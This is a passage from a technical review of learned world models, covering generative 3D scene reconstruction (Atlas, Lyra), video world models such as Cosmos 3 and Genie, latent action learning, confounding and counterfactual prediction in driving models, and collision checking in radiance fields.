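Atlas, which World Labs released to selected partners in September 2026, also shifts from prior to likelihood as it receives more photographs. In the garden demonstration described earlier, it invented the cottage and the main house until photographs of both were added, which moved them from U to V. In a larger demonstration, it generated flights over Stanford's Main Quad using between two and 25 photographs taken on the ground.

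Atlas works on a sequence of texts, images, camera poses and depth maps. Each image and depth map comes with a camera pose, so the model has a position in space for each one. It generates new elements one at a time, starting from noise and removing it in steps, and each new element depends on the earlier ones. If the model invents a house in one view, that view can therefore guide the next, which helps to keep the house the same as the camera moves around it. Generated views that agree about a surface are weaker evidence that it exists than separate photographs that agree, because the later views may only repeat the model's first guess.

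World Labs reports that Atlas reconstructs geometry better than five specialised open-source models. Its average depth-relative error over seven benchmarks was 2.5%, against 2.9% for the next best model. Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven, though its lead on one of those six, the driving dataset KITTI, was very small (6.00% against 6.02%). The company ran the baselines itself and gave the models the camera poses. Rubloff notes in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that every published figure is the company's own measurement, and that it released no paper, model card or code alongside the figures.

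The benchmark also requires one 3D point per input pixel, so it scores only V. Its results support the claim that Atlas accurately reconstructs the garden in the photograph, but they don't measure how often a house Atlas invents resembles the real one.

### From generated views to explicit 3D

Many simulators need a 3D file as well as images. The blobs in a splat overlap and fade at their edges, so they don't mark exactly where an object begins. Marble exports a collision mesh along with the splat, and the mesh marks these boundaries with a surface of triangles. If Marble added a wall that wasn't in its input, that wall is solid in the mesh, and a simulated robot will stop at it.

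World Labs warns that generated geometry can look right and still have the wrong scale or surfaces that intersect themselves, leading to nonsensical physics. A mug generated at twice its proper dimensions has eight times the volume, so a physics engine that computes weight from volume and density would make it eight times too heavy.

Bahmani, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyra*, start from a video model and train it to produce splats:

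1. An image generator makes a picture from a text prompt, and the program estimates its depth to make a coloured point cloud.
2. The program renders the point cloud along six camera paths and marks the areas that the original picture doesn't cover. A video model fills in those areas, producing 121 frames per path in compressed form.
3. The video model's usual decoder turns the compressed codes into frames. A new decoder turns the same codes into one set of Gaussian blobs.
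4. Training adjusts the new decoder until renderings of the blobs match the frames. An extra depth term is necessary because matching colours alone often gave flattened geometry.

After training, Lyra produces a splat from one image without fitting. Photographs of real places from several angles are scarce, and the splat decoder is trained without them. The drawback is that the decoder is trained to match the video model's output, so a low training loss shows only that its splats agree with that output, not that they match the real place.

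### Invented surfaces and missing consequences

During generation, Lyra's pipeline has a mask that separates visible areas from areas to fill in, but the finished splat does not include it. Each blob has 14 numbers, for position, size, rotation, opacity and colour, and none of them indicates whether the blob came from the photograph or from the prior. The renderer therefore draws an invented floor as solidly as an observed one. A robot that plans a route behind a sofa in such a scene may be relying on floor that no camera recorded. In an ordinary splat, the same area would often be a hole, which at least shows the user that data is missing. Developers could keep the mask with the file, or generate several completions and check where they differ.

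More photographs can correct a floor that these models have filled in wrongly, but they can't make the models predict what a push will do. VGGT-Ω is the clearest example because it handles moving scenes well. Wang and colleagues found that its internal features separate a moving dancer from a static crowd, even though nobody had labelled the motion. But the network isn't given the order of the frames. It receives the same set of images whether a mug slides left or slides back to the right, so it has no basis for predicting the mug's next position.

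VGGT-Ω's geometry can still help an agent act. When the team fed its registers to an existing robot policy, average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, rose from 97.1% to 98.5%. The policy had learned from demonstrations which actions to take, and the registers gave it better information about where things were.

Atlas takes a kind of action as input, since its user chooses the camera path. World Labs asked outside raters which of two videos followed the intended path better, and the raters preferred Atlas to every rival, by 75% to 25% in the closest case. But a camera path controls only the viewpoint and can't specify a force on the mug.

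A video generator can lose the ability to predict future frames when it is adapted for reconstruction. *VG3R* (2026) turns the video generator Wan2.1 into a reconstruction model. The adapted model keeps most of what Wan2.1 learned from video, but it outputs the depth of the frames it receives instead of generating new frames that follow them.

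## Training a generative world model on many scenes

Like VGGT, a generative world model learns from many scenes, but it is trained to predict frames it has not been given, usually the next ones. This requires no human labeling, because predictions made from the earlier part of each video can be checked against the later part.

### Tokeniser, dynamics network and decoder

Most generative world models have an encoder, a predictor and a decoder. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system had small versions of all three. For a car-racing game, the encoder compressed each 64-by-64-pixel frame to 32 numbers. The predictor, a second network, used those numbers, the driver's action and a running memory of earlier steps to predict the next 32 numbers. The decoder could turn the result back into a picture. The prediction was a mixture of several bell curves, so the model could treat quite different next frames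 as likely. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the system on 10,000 episodes of random driving in that game, and it was useful only for that game.

Later researchers kept the design but trained on a wider range of data. Hou and colleagues attribute current interest in world models to this kind of reinforcement learning together with large-scale generative modelling, especially of video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's first Genie model as a step in this direction because it learned interactive environments from unlabelled videos.

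*Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a family of openly released models, describes a current version of each part. The tokeniser turns each block of 32 by 32 pixels, over four frames, into one token. At a resolution of 832 by 480, four frames become one latent frame of 26 × 15 = 390 tokens. The first frame of a clip gets its own latent frame, so an eight-second clip of 189 frames becomes 48 latent frames, or 18,720 tokens, in place of about 75 million pixels. NVIDIA took this tokeniser from an existing video generator, Wan2.2, and left it unchanged throughout training. If the tokeniser loses a detail, such as a small chip in the mug's glaze, the later parts cannot recover it.

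The dynamics network is a transformer with two halves, a reasoner and a generator. The reasoner processes text and images in order, much like a chatbot that accepts pictures. The generator receives the latents of the known frames, with random noise in place of the unknown ones, and turns the noise into latents for the unknown frames. It can use everything in the reasoner, but no information flows the other way.

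The decoder then turns the predicted latents into pixels. This step is only necessary when someone wants to look at the result. When NVIDIA adapted Cosmos 3 to control a robot arm, it skipped decoding to save time.

These latents are compressed observations, so they are not the state. The mug's weight affects the predictions only if the network has inferred it from something visible, such as how the mug moved.

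### Learning to remove noise

Let x₀ be the true latents of the future frames and ε random noise of the same size. Let c be whatever the network receives as given, such as past frames, a text description and, in some models, actions. For each training clip, the program picks a noise level σ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_σ = (1 − σ) x₀ + σ ε

The network v_θ receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the clean latents:

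L = E ‖v_θ(x_σ, σ, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

E is the average over clips, noise and noise levels. This method is called flow matching. Diffusion models are closely related but usually predict ε itself. The past frames have no noise added, and the loss excludes them.

To generate a video, the program starts with pure noise at σ = 1 and moves to σ = 0 in steps of size h:

x_{σ−h} = x_σ − h v_θ(x_σ, σ, c)

The noise lets the model choose among futures. Suppose a single number describes the outcome of a push, with x₀ = +1 if the mug slides and −1 if it tips over, and that the two are equally likely. A network trained with squared error to output the future directly would do best by always answering 0, which on screen would be a ghostly blend of a sliding mug and a tipping one. In flow matching, the best estimate of x₀ given a mixture x at noise level σ is

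tanh((1 − σ) x / σ²).

At σ = 1 this is also 0. For x = 0.25 it is 0.46 when σ = 0.5, and above 0.999 when σ = 0.2. The early steps therefore move samples toward the average, and the later steps move each sample toward one outcome. With a perfectly trained network and small steps, positive starting noise always ends at +1 and negative noise at −1, so half the samples show a slide and half a tip.

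This objective trains the model to predict everything the tokeniser preserves, including textures, shadows and the pattern on the wallpaper. That makes good video, but the loss weights every token equally. If the mug covers four of the 390 tokens in a latent frame, it accounts for about 1% of the terms in the loss, even when it is the only object that matters for the robot's task.

### Predicting without drawing

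Other developers leave out the decoder and train the model to predict its own description of the future. A typical loss is

L = ‖P(f(x_past), a) − sg[f̄(x_future)]‖₁,

where f is an encoder, P the predictor, a the action if there is one, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute differences. The encoder f̄ is a slowly updated copy of f, and sg means that gradient descent does not adjust f̄ to make the target easier. Without some such precaution, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every frame the same code. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known model of this type.

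Cosmos 3 also predicts codes instead of pixels, but its tokeniser had to learn codes from which a decoder could redraw the frame. The second loss doesn't require this, so the encoder can discard the unpredictable flicker of leaves outside the kitchen window and keep the position of the mug, which helps to predict later frames. It may also discard the level of the coffee, and a developer may not notice because there is no picture to check. When the push could end in two ways, a predictor that outputs a single code will again average the outcomes unless the developer adds a source of randomness.

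Hou and colleagues say that prediction in image space preserves more detail about space, time and interaction than prediction in a latent state. They add that their focus on video models reflects what researchers have recently built, and doesn't imply that pixels are the best level of description for controlling a robot.

### Data and training stages in Cosmos 3

NVIDIA trained the reasoner first, then initialized the generator with its weights. This turned an 8-billion-parameter transformer into the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Nano, and a 32-billion-parameter one into the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Super. NVIDIA added a 4-billion-parameter model, Edge, after the launch, according to *LLM Info*, its list of current models.

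| Stage | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner pre-training | 22.0 million samples, mostly images with text | Describing images and answering questions about them |
| Reasoner fine-tuning | 2.2 million samples, half of them video with text | The same for robotics, driving and places such as warehouses |
| Generator pre-training | 767 million images, 347.7 million video clips | Generating images, video and sound |
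| Generator mid-training | 15.6 million images, 74.7 million clips, 61,300 hours of recordings with actions | Rare physical situations, and the link between actions and what follows |
| Post-training | Small specialised sets, such as 350 hours of one type of robot arm | One task for each specialised version |

NVIDIA pre-trained Nano's generator on 31 trillion tokens using 1,024 GPUs, and Super's on 18 trillion using 2,048. Mid-training added about 2 trillion tokens for each. To make the training clips, NVIDIA cut 3 billion raw videos at scene changes and removed near-duplicates and rotated, split-screen and static footage.

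Only part of this training consists of continuing a video. The generator started from text alone in 76% of the pre-training samples, received one starting frame in 16%, and received the first five frames in 8%. A single frame can't show whether a mug is at rest or already sliding, so only the five-frame samples gave the network information about how fast objects were moving before it predicted where they would go.

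The captions also make it less clear that the model learned to predict. NVIDIA used other models to write a structured description of every clip, including its motion and interactions, and gave these descriptions to the generator during training. If the caption describes the mug falling off the table, the generator can learn to draw the fall convincingly without learning when mugs fall. To get a prediction from such a model, a user has to describe the situation in the prompt and leave out the result.

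### Generating frame by frame

In its basic form, Cosmos 3 generates all the frames of a clip together. Attention runs both ways in time, so the last second can influence the first, and a user can't intervene halfway through. An interactive model has to produce the frames in order. If z_t is the latent frame at step t and a_t the action, the probability of a whole video is

p(z₁, …, z_T | a₁, …, a_T) = ∏ₜ p(z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}, a₁, …, a_t).

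Each factor represents a complete denoising run, and its result becomes part of the past for the next one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe Genie 3 as working this way. It generates 24 frames a second at 720p and must account for the growing record of earlier frames several times a second as the user's inputs arrive.

Speed is a serious obstacle to interactive use. *CosmosAlign* (2026), which adapts Cosmos3-Nano to traffic video, describes a 35-step sampler. At 24 frames a second and four frames per latent frame, an interactive version with that sampler would need 210 passes through the network every second. Developers therefore use distillation, which trains a student network to reach the same result in fewer steps. With four steps, the model would need 24 passes a second.

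On 5 November, NVIDIA (2026) announced the latest Cosmos release, which is for interactive simulation. It consists of four 16-billion-parameter models that need only four steps, according to *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026). NVIDIA also trained the student model on frames that the model had generated itself, because in use it predicts from its own earlier output instead of real video, and small errors would otherwise build up.

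The same start can lead to different videos because each run begins with different noise. *CosmosAlign* uses this to draw four forecasts for each traffic clip from the same five frames, with different random seeds. Some of the variation reflects facts that the frames don't show. For the opaque mug in the first section, a gentle push would move the mug in 55% of an ideal model's samples, the average of 90% for an empty mug and 20% for a full one.

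A real model's samples may not match these proportions. Many samplers, including the one in *CosmosAlign*, use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the text prompt at each step and tends to make the samples more alike. The mug moving in nine samples out of ten is therefore only weak evidence that its probability of moving is 90%.

### Where the scene is kept

A splat file stores the particular kitchen that someone photographed. The camera pose determines the image, so a viewer who leaves the table and comes back an hour later sees the same mug in the same place. A video model uses the same weights for every kitchen. Only the earlier frames distinguish this kitchen from others, and the model can use only as many of them as fit in its context.

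Video fills a model's context quickly. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on sequences of 74,000 tokens and on clips of at most 400 frames at 832 by 480 pixels, which is just under 17 seconds at 24 frames a second. A full minute at that resolution would take about 140,000 tokens, nearly twice the training sequence length. Because attention compares every token with every other, it would need more than three times as many comparisons.

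Genie 3 supports a few minutes of interaction, and its visual memory extends back about one minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter show trees beside a building that stay the same as they go in and out of view. They call this consistency emergent, meaning that no explicit 3D representation produces it, and the passage quoted earlier contrasts Genie 3 with NeRFs and splats on this basis. Without such a representation, the mug is not guaranteed to be there when the user returns.

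Genie 3's successor, released in October 2026, still has the problem. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents it as the company's most realistic and interactive world model, with sound and live text instructions, but gives a limit of about a minute of continuous interaction, less than for Genie 3. The company doesn't explain the reduction. It says that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around. Like Genie 3, the model can't reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy.

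Forgetting affects a model's predictions as well as the appearance of its scenes. Suppose the first gentle push moves the mug. The mug is then 82% likely to be empty, and a second gentle push should move it about 77% of the time. A model that no longer has the first push in its context would put the chance of movement back at 55%, and might show the mug staying in place like a full one, even though it slid easily a moment ago.

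Smooth video can hide inconsistencies in the world it shows. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, which means that neighbouring frames differ only slightly, from consistency of the underlying world, which means that some possible sequence of events could have produced the whole video. If a blue mug turns red while a robot arm hides it, neighbouring frames still differ only slightly, so the video is temporally coherent, but the world it shows is inconsistent.

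In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight interactive video models recover a place after the camera turns away. They recorded 600 camera paths in 33 computer-generated scenes. In one kind of trial, they gave six open models the recording of the first 270 degrees of a full turn, had each generate the last 90, and compared its final frame with the recorded one. In another, the camera moved forward and turned round, so the model had to show, from a new position, things it had already seen. Recovering a scene was generally harder from new viewpoints than from old ones.

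Giving every model the same real history matters because a model that generates its own may drift off the path and then seem to have forgotten the scene when it is only showing the wrong place. Si and colleagues also ran the whole interaction without the real history, and the models' strengths and weaknesses could look markedly different. They tested Genie 3 only without it, through its public web service, with a language model as the judge, so its results mix memory with path-following and image quality. All the recorded scenes were also static, so the comparison with real frames tests whether a model remembers a scene, but not whether it can predict changes that happen off camera, such as a pan boiling over.

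### Giving a video model a 3D memory

One remedy is to store more of the past outside the context and fetch the useful parts. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) describes WorldMem, which stores all earlier latents with the place, viewing direction and time of each. VRAG searches its past for similar observations, but its memory grows with every frame. *Geometry-Aware Rotary Position Embedding for Consistent Video World Model* (2026) discusses Context-as-Memory, which picks frames whose field of view overlaps with that of the frame to be generated. *Spatial Memory Intelligence* (2026) uses a multimodal language model to group views of the same area, thin out each group, retrieve views according to the coming action, and filter out unreliable ones.

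An explicit 3D memory goes further and merges the frames into a single model of the place. In a typical design, a program estimates the depth of each new frame and adds its points to a shared cloud. When the camera turns back, whether after ten seconds or ten minutes, the program renders the cloud from the new pose, and the video model uses this rough picture as a guide, so it can show the same table again. This memory is a per-scene reconstruction, built during generation from the video model's own frames.

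An explicit memory, such as a point cloud, also has the faults of a reconstruction. *WorldCrafter* (2026) reports that such memories depend on accurate geometry and have difficulty with moving scenes. If a robot pushes a mug ten centimetres, a cloud that only accumulates points will contain the mug in both places. *WorldCrafter* instead trains a compact memory together with the video model, starting from encoders already trained for 3D reconstruction. *Geometry-Aware Rotary Position Embedding* builds the geometric relation between views into the attention mechanism, without a separate memory.

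If a model predicts changes directly in 3D, an object such as a mug has the same position from every viewpoint. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues trained a network that uses particles and a 3D grid to predict how a scene changes under the actions of two robot arms. It runs at over 50 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. A user can view the same rollout from any side, as with a dynamic splat, but unlike a dynamic splat, the network also responds to new actions.

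A more drastic option is to have ordinary software hold the state of the world and use a video model only to draw it. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs of this kind, in which the software is a game engine or a program. *AgentGarten* (2026) trains Cosmos3-Nano to draw realistic video from depth and surface directions. Sim-Transfer, one of NVIDIA's November models, does the same for a physics simulator, which computes the contacts. O'Shei considers this far more reliable for testing robot policies than a network that has to model inertia, though the post gives no measurements. In all these designs the video model supplies only the observation model from the first section, so whether the mug slides the right distance depends on the friction value set in the simulator.

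### What "unseen scenes" means

A model generalises to unseen scenes if, with its parameters fixed, it predicts well in places absent from its training data. A new kitchen with familiar cupboards is an easy test, because it differs from the training kitchens only in its details and the 347.7 million clips will include many similar kitchens. A new kind of place, or a familiar place where unusual things happen, is a much harder test.

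NVIDIA found that its large pre-training set still covered rare settings such as robotics, driving and warehouses thinly, and that the model often performed poorly there on physical interactions and behaviour over longer periods. To fill the gap, it added simulated footage of collisions, robots and traffic to the mid-training data. Wang and colleagues warn users of their online demo that the cloth will look strange if they push the arms to positions not in the training data.

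The evidence for generalisation is strongest for appearance. Cosmos3-Super's image-to-video version ranked first among open models on Artificial Analysis, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of videos. These votes show that a model can continue many different pictures convincingly. But the voters have no recording of what happened next in the real place, so a model may lose no votes for making a mug slide twice as far as it should. The shared-history trials in *SceneMemBench* are stricter. They test whether a model can recover a static place from a new history by comparing its output with held-out frames from scenes it was not fitted to.

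Testing whether a model can predict consequences in unseen scenes requires a different experiment, in which someone pushes mugs in kitchens absent from the training data and compares how far they slide with the model's predictions. It is hard to confirm that a kitchen is absent when the model was trained on clips from 3 billion videos. NVIDIA removed near-duplicate clips from the training set, but one of the remaining clips may still closely match a test scene.

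## How actions enter a learned world model

Developers of an action-conditioned world model have to choose how to represent an action and where to feed it into the network. They also need recordings from which the model can learn what each action causes. Getting these recordings is harder, because people choose their actions for reasons that a camera often doesn't record.

### Commands, paths and text

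The most direct way to give a world model an action is as the motor command that a robot or vehicle logged while its camera was filming, such as joint angles for an arm, or speed and rate of turn for a car. But the same numbers can mean different movements on different arms. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by converting commands into pictures. It draws the robot in each commanded pose, as each camera would see it, and gives these drawings to the world model. The drawings line up with the video only if the camera poses are right, and in public datasets they often aren't. In videos generated for the AgiBot dataset, correcting the camera poses reduced the error in the position of the robot's hand from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels.

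Developers can also supply the path that a camera or vehicle should follow. The driving model in *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) takes as input the positions the car should pass through over the next four seconds, two per second. The model doesn't have to learn how the steering wheel and pedals produce a path, but it also can't predict when the car would be unable to follow the path, for example on ice.

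Text is the least specific action format. Hou and colleagues distinguish motor commands, which specify how the agent moves, from language, which specifies what future it should bring about. The instruction "pick up the mug" names the result, so a generated video of a successful lift matches it even if the real gripper would have missed.

### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Most video on the internet comes with no record of anyone's actions. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, trained a world model on 30,000 hours of platform-game video without knowing which buttons the players had pressed. They had the network infer a latent action for each step:

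1. An encoder receives the frames up to time t and also frame t+1, and picks one of eight codes.
2. A decoder receives the frames up to time t and the code, and tries to reconstruct frame t+1.
3. A separate dynamics network learns to generate the next frame from the earlier frames and the same code.

A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too few to describe a picture. The decoder therefore has to predict most of the next frame from the earlier ones, and the code is most useful if it records something that can't be predicted from them, such as whether the character jumps. After training, Bruce and colleagues discard the encoder and decoder, and the player picks a code from 0 to 7 at each step. The codes are unlabelled, so players learn what each one does by trying it. Each code kept the same meaning across starting images.

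Researchers had been inferring actions from unlabelled video since at least 2018, but Genie was the first model to turn internet video into playable environments in this way. It worked well partly because in a platform game the player causes much of what changes on screen. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified, linear version in which the next observation is

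o′ = o + q + ε,

where q is the change caused by the agent and ε is every other change. If neither depends on o, training the code to reconstruct o′ amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε, which keeps the directions with the most variance. Suppose that a gripper's movement changes the picture with variance 1 and camera shake changes it, in an unrelated direction, with variance 4. A code consisting of one number will then store the shake.

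Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that a code can also carry the appearance of the next frame. They used two versions of the same robot recordings, one with the original robot and one with a different robot drawn in its place. They gave the encoder a first frame with the original robot and a next frame with the substitute. The decoder received only the first frame and the code, yet it drew something close to the substitute. It was copying the next frame through the code instead of predicting it from the action.

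*LAFP* (2026) cites several studies in which labelling around 10% of the data with true actions significantly improved policies trained on the latent actions. *Segment to Focus* (2026) needs no labels because it uses an existing segmentation network to find the agent's pixels and counts reconstruction errors only there. It did about as well as a method with labels. This approach should give a better code for what the arm did, but a separate network still has to learn what happened to the mug.

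Video generators may already separate actions from scenery fairly well. *DreamX* (2026) learns latent actions with a video diffusion model and reports comparable performance with and without action labels. Altering these latent actions disrupted a grasp but left the surrounding scene largely unchanged. This result is better evidence of separation than accurate reconstruction, which Wu and colleagues consider a weak sign of control. They also want a latent action to stay the same when the camera or background moves, which this experiment doesn't test.

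### Where the signal enters the network

The simplest method is to attach the action to the input as extra channels, repeated at every pixel. Another is to let it adjust the features h inside the network:

h ← h (1 + γ(a)) + β(a),

where γ and β are learned functions of the action a. Bruce and colleagues add a learned vector for each code to the network's internal representation, which gave players better control than attaching the code to the frame. ReSim encodes its list of positions and feeds it in alongside the video latents. DreamTrue processes its robot drawings in a side branch, whose outputs it adds to the corresponding layers of the main network.

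A network can have an action input and make little use of it. A car that has been turning left for half a second will probably keep turning left, so the earlier frames already reveal most of the next action. In *Does the Action Matter?*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) measured how much three otherwise identical networks relied on the action. Each network predicted a map of a street scene about half a second ahead, with every pixel labelled as road, car, pole and so on. The scores below give the average overlap between predicted and true regions on the Cityscapes dataset, in percent.

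| | No action input | Extra channels | Adjusted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the true action | 57.0 | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| With an action from another drive | 57.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 |

Giving a network the true action raises its accuracy by at most 2.5 points, while giving it a wrong one lowers accuracy by up to 23.2 points. The two networks with an action input are almost equally accurate, but one depends on the action much more than the other, a difference the usual accuracy score doesn't show. In a synthetic environment where the next action usually differed from the last, the two networks depended on the action about equally.

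These tests show that the forecast changes with the action, but not whether the change is correct. The forecast is scored against the true map from the drive that took place, so even a network that perfectly predicted the result of the other action would score lower.

### What follows an action and what the action causes

Suppose a car is approaching a traffic light that its camera can't see yet. The light is red 30% of the time. Drivers often know more than the camera shows, because they have driven the road before or can see past the van in front. They brake early in 90% of red cases and 10% of green ones. Among the recordings in which the driver brakes, the share with a red light is

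(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

A world model trained only on observations of drivers will therefore assign a probability of 0.79 to a red light after the action "brake". That is correct when the driver chose to brake. But if an engineer makes the car brake at this point, the probability of a red light is still 0.30, because braking doesn't affect the light.

Causal inference writes the engineer's question with a "do", meaning that someone sets the action from outside. Let h be the history that the model receives and s the hidden part of the state, here the colour of the light. Then

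p(future | h, a) = Σₛ p(future | h, s, a) p(s | h, a)

p(future | h, do(a)) = Σₛ p(future | h, s, a) p(s | h).

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, which makes the action evidence about the hidden state in the first formula but not in the second. The belief update for the opaque mug took the second form, because the push changed the robot's belief only through what the robot saw afterwards.

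The model is also wrong about not braking. In the recordings, only 0.03 / 0.66, or about 5%, of the drivers who kept their speed met a red light. A planner that relies on the model would therefore calculate that keeping its speed makes a green light almost certain, but it would meet red lights more than six times as often as predicted.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls such errors delusions. In its smallest example, an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the chance is one half. In a longer simulation, a model had to find the best of five slot machines. When it treated its own past choices as evidence about which machine was best, it tended to repeat them and often settled on the wrong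 machine. It tried more machines and found the best one when it treated its choices as interventions instead.

The problem disappears if the history contains everything that influenced both the recorded choice and the outcome. Once the traffic light is in view, for instance, the driver's braking adds no information about its colour. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations are rich enough, which should cover many ordinary video predictions. The two formulas also agree if whoever chose the recorded actions had no information beyond the history, as with a policy driving from the same camera or a program choosing at random.

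More recordings of human drivers don't solve this problem. According to Ortega and colleagues, it would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. Giving the model a longer memory helps only if the extra frames show what the driver knew. Robot data can have the same flaw. For example, a human operator may see that a mug is full and grip it more firmly. If the robot's camera shows only the side of the mug, a model may learn to infer a full mug from a firm grip.

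Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that recordings can fail to determine an action's effects for two reasons. The people recorded may never have tried the action, or they may have acted on information missing from the recorded history. Yu also constructs a case with two actions in which any method that learns only from recordings must do badly in some environment, while a single informative trial is enough to find the better action. In the traffic light example, engineers could have a test car brake at randomly chosen moments and see how often the light is red.

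A third question is what would have happened on one particular drive if the driver had acted differently. Suppose the recording shows that the driver did not brake and that the light turned out to be red. If the driver had braked, the light would still have been red.

| Question | Evidence about the light | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| What do we expect after seeing a driver brake? | The driver's decision | 0.79 |
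| What happens if we make the car brake? | Only the history | 0.30 |
| What if this driver, who met a red light, had braked? | The rest of the recording | 1 |

Developers of driving models often say their models answer the third question. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual method gives the model the history and the new action, but not the rest of the recording. They built 186 test cases in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same traffic with a different action and record the correct video. In one type of case, a car pulls out of a side street after the history ends. Two existing models averaged 0.38 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 means the predicted video matches a drive without the event and 1 means it matches the correct video.

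The team then turned the recorded frames into coloured 3D points, viewed these from the car's new positions, and had the same models fill in only the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. This method combines a rough reconstruction of one drive with a model trained on many drives. It relies on the other vehicles behaving as they did in the recording, which is a reasonable assumption over the one second that the tests cover but not over ten seconds.

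### Models that complete failed grasps

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few missed grasps or dropped objects. When a gripper closes near a mug and rises, the mug nearly always rises with it. A model can therefore reach a low training loss even if its predictions don't depend on whether the fingers touched the mug. If the gripper instead closes three centimetres to one side, the model may still predict that the mug will rise. A planner that uses the model to search for actions could well choose this failed grasp.

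Li and colleagues address this success bias with a second stage of training. They take a recorded movement, shift the hand's final position, and compute the joint angles for the altered path. No one filmed the altered movement, so there is no correct video to compare the prediction with. But people can still spot defects, such as an object rising without being held. The team collected human judgments of such defects and trained a vision-language model on 31,600 labelled videos to detect them. They then used this model to score DreamTrue's predictions and trained DreamTrue with reinforcement learning to get better scores.

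On 160 altered actions, the share of videos in which human judges saw an implausible interaction fell from 48% before this training stage to 6% after it. The similarity between the robot's movement and the commanded path hardly changed, rising from 0.874 to 0.883. A model can therefore generate gripper movement that closely follows the command and still show the object behaving implausibly in nearly half of its videos. GE-Sim 2.0, a competing model, had a defect rate of 7.5%, so this kind of training may not be the only way to reduce such errors.

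Plausible outcomes can still be wrong, so Li and colleagues also compared predictions with known results. Four robot policies attempted three tasks for a two-armed robot in RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator. They produced 240 action trajectories, 96 of which succeeded. DreamTrue and an earlier model, Ctrl-World, each generated a video from each trajectory and its starting view. Human judges decided whether each video showed a success, without knowing which model had made it.

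| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate, percentage points | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |

The error is averaged over 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, with ten trajectories in each. Nearly all of the improvement comes from failures that Ctrl-World had shown as successes, as expected if the success bias had fallen. But Ctrl-World is a different model, not DreamTrue before its second stage, so the drop from 12.92 to 7.08 can't be attributed to that stage alone. The detector also penalises only what looks wrong. If a mug could plausibly slip or stay in the gripper, the detector can't determine which would happen, and Li and colleagues warn that it may reward a physically incorrect video when the contact is hidden from view.

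Driving data has a similar gap, since people seldom steer off the road on purpose. Models may also only partly carry out an unusual command, as the driver-assistance company comma.ai found when it commanded a swerve. Yang and colleagues therefore added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to about four million clips of real driving. Some of the simulated cars followed a competent driving program, and others had random steering and speed. The random driving supplies the missing crashes and departures from the road. Random actions also can't depend on anything hidden from the camera, so in those clips the link between an action and what follows it is causal.

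With the simulated clips in training, ReSim's predictions also followed commands better in real scenes. On 540 clips from the Waymo dataset, which the model had not trained on, the difference between the commanded path and the path in the generated video was 0.86 with the simulated clips and 1.18 without them. Recorded videos of the real drives scored 0.58 on the same measure.

Training on the simulated clips also helped ReSim choose between two driving policies in 300 scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. The chosen drives scored 74.1 with the clips in training and 69.7 without them, while always choosing the better policy would have scored 94.2. The Waymo result covers only ordinary driving, because nobody has real footage of the same car deliberately leaving the road. For dangerous actions, Yang and colleagues asked people which model's video looked more realistic and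 followed the path better. ReSim received the most votes, but the voters couldn't check whether a real car would have ended up in the same place.

### What a per-scene reconstruction does with an action

A static per-scene reconstruction accepts only one kind of action, a change of camera pose, and geometry determines the result. If the scale of the reconstruction is right, the renderer moves the viewpoint by exactly the commanded amount, even if no camera moved that way during the capture. The reason for the movement doesn't affect the rendered scene either, so a splat of a junction photographed with the light on red shows red whether or not the simulated car brakes.

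A per-scene 3D reconstruction can be rendered from a new camera position, but the renderer has no input for other actions, such as pushing a mug, so it can't predict their results. A learned world model returns a video for any action in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the video may give no sign that the prediction is unreliable.

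## Making a reconstructed scene respond to actions

To make a reconstructed scene respond to a push, engineers connect it to a physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move under forces. To predict whether a moving robot will hit something, they just need to know where the surfaces are.

### Checking for collisions in a radiance field

A NeRF doesn't mark points as solid or empty. It stores a density σ, and over a short distance ℓ the scene stops light with a probability of about σℓ. Adamkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World*, assume that whatever stops light also stops a robot. They represent the robot's body as a set of points. If point b moves a distance ℓ_b during one time step, then

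P(collision) ≤ Σ_b σ(b) ℓ_b.

The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, but the paper prints this inequality reversed.

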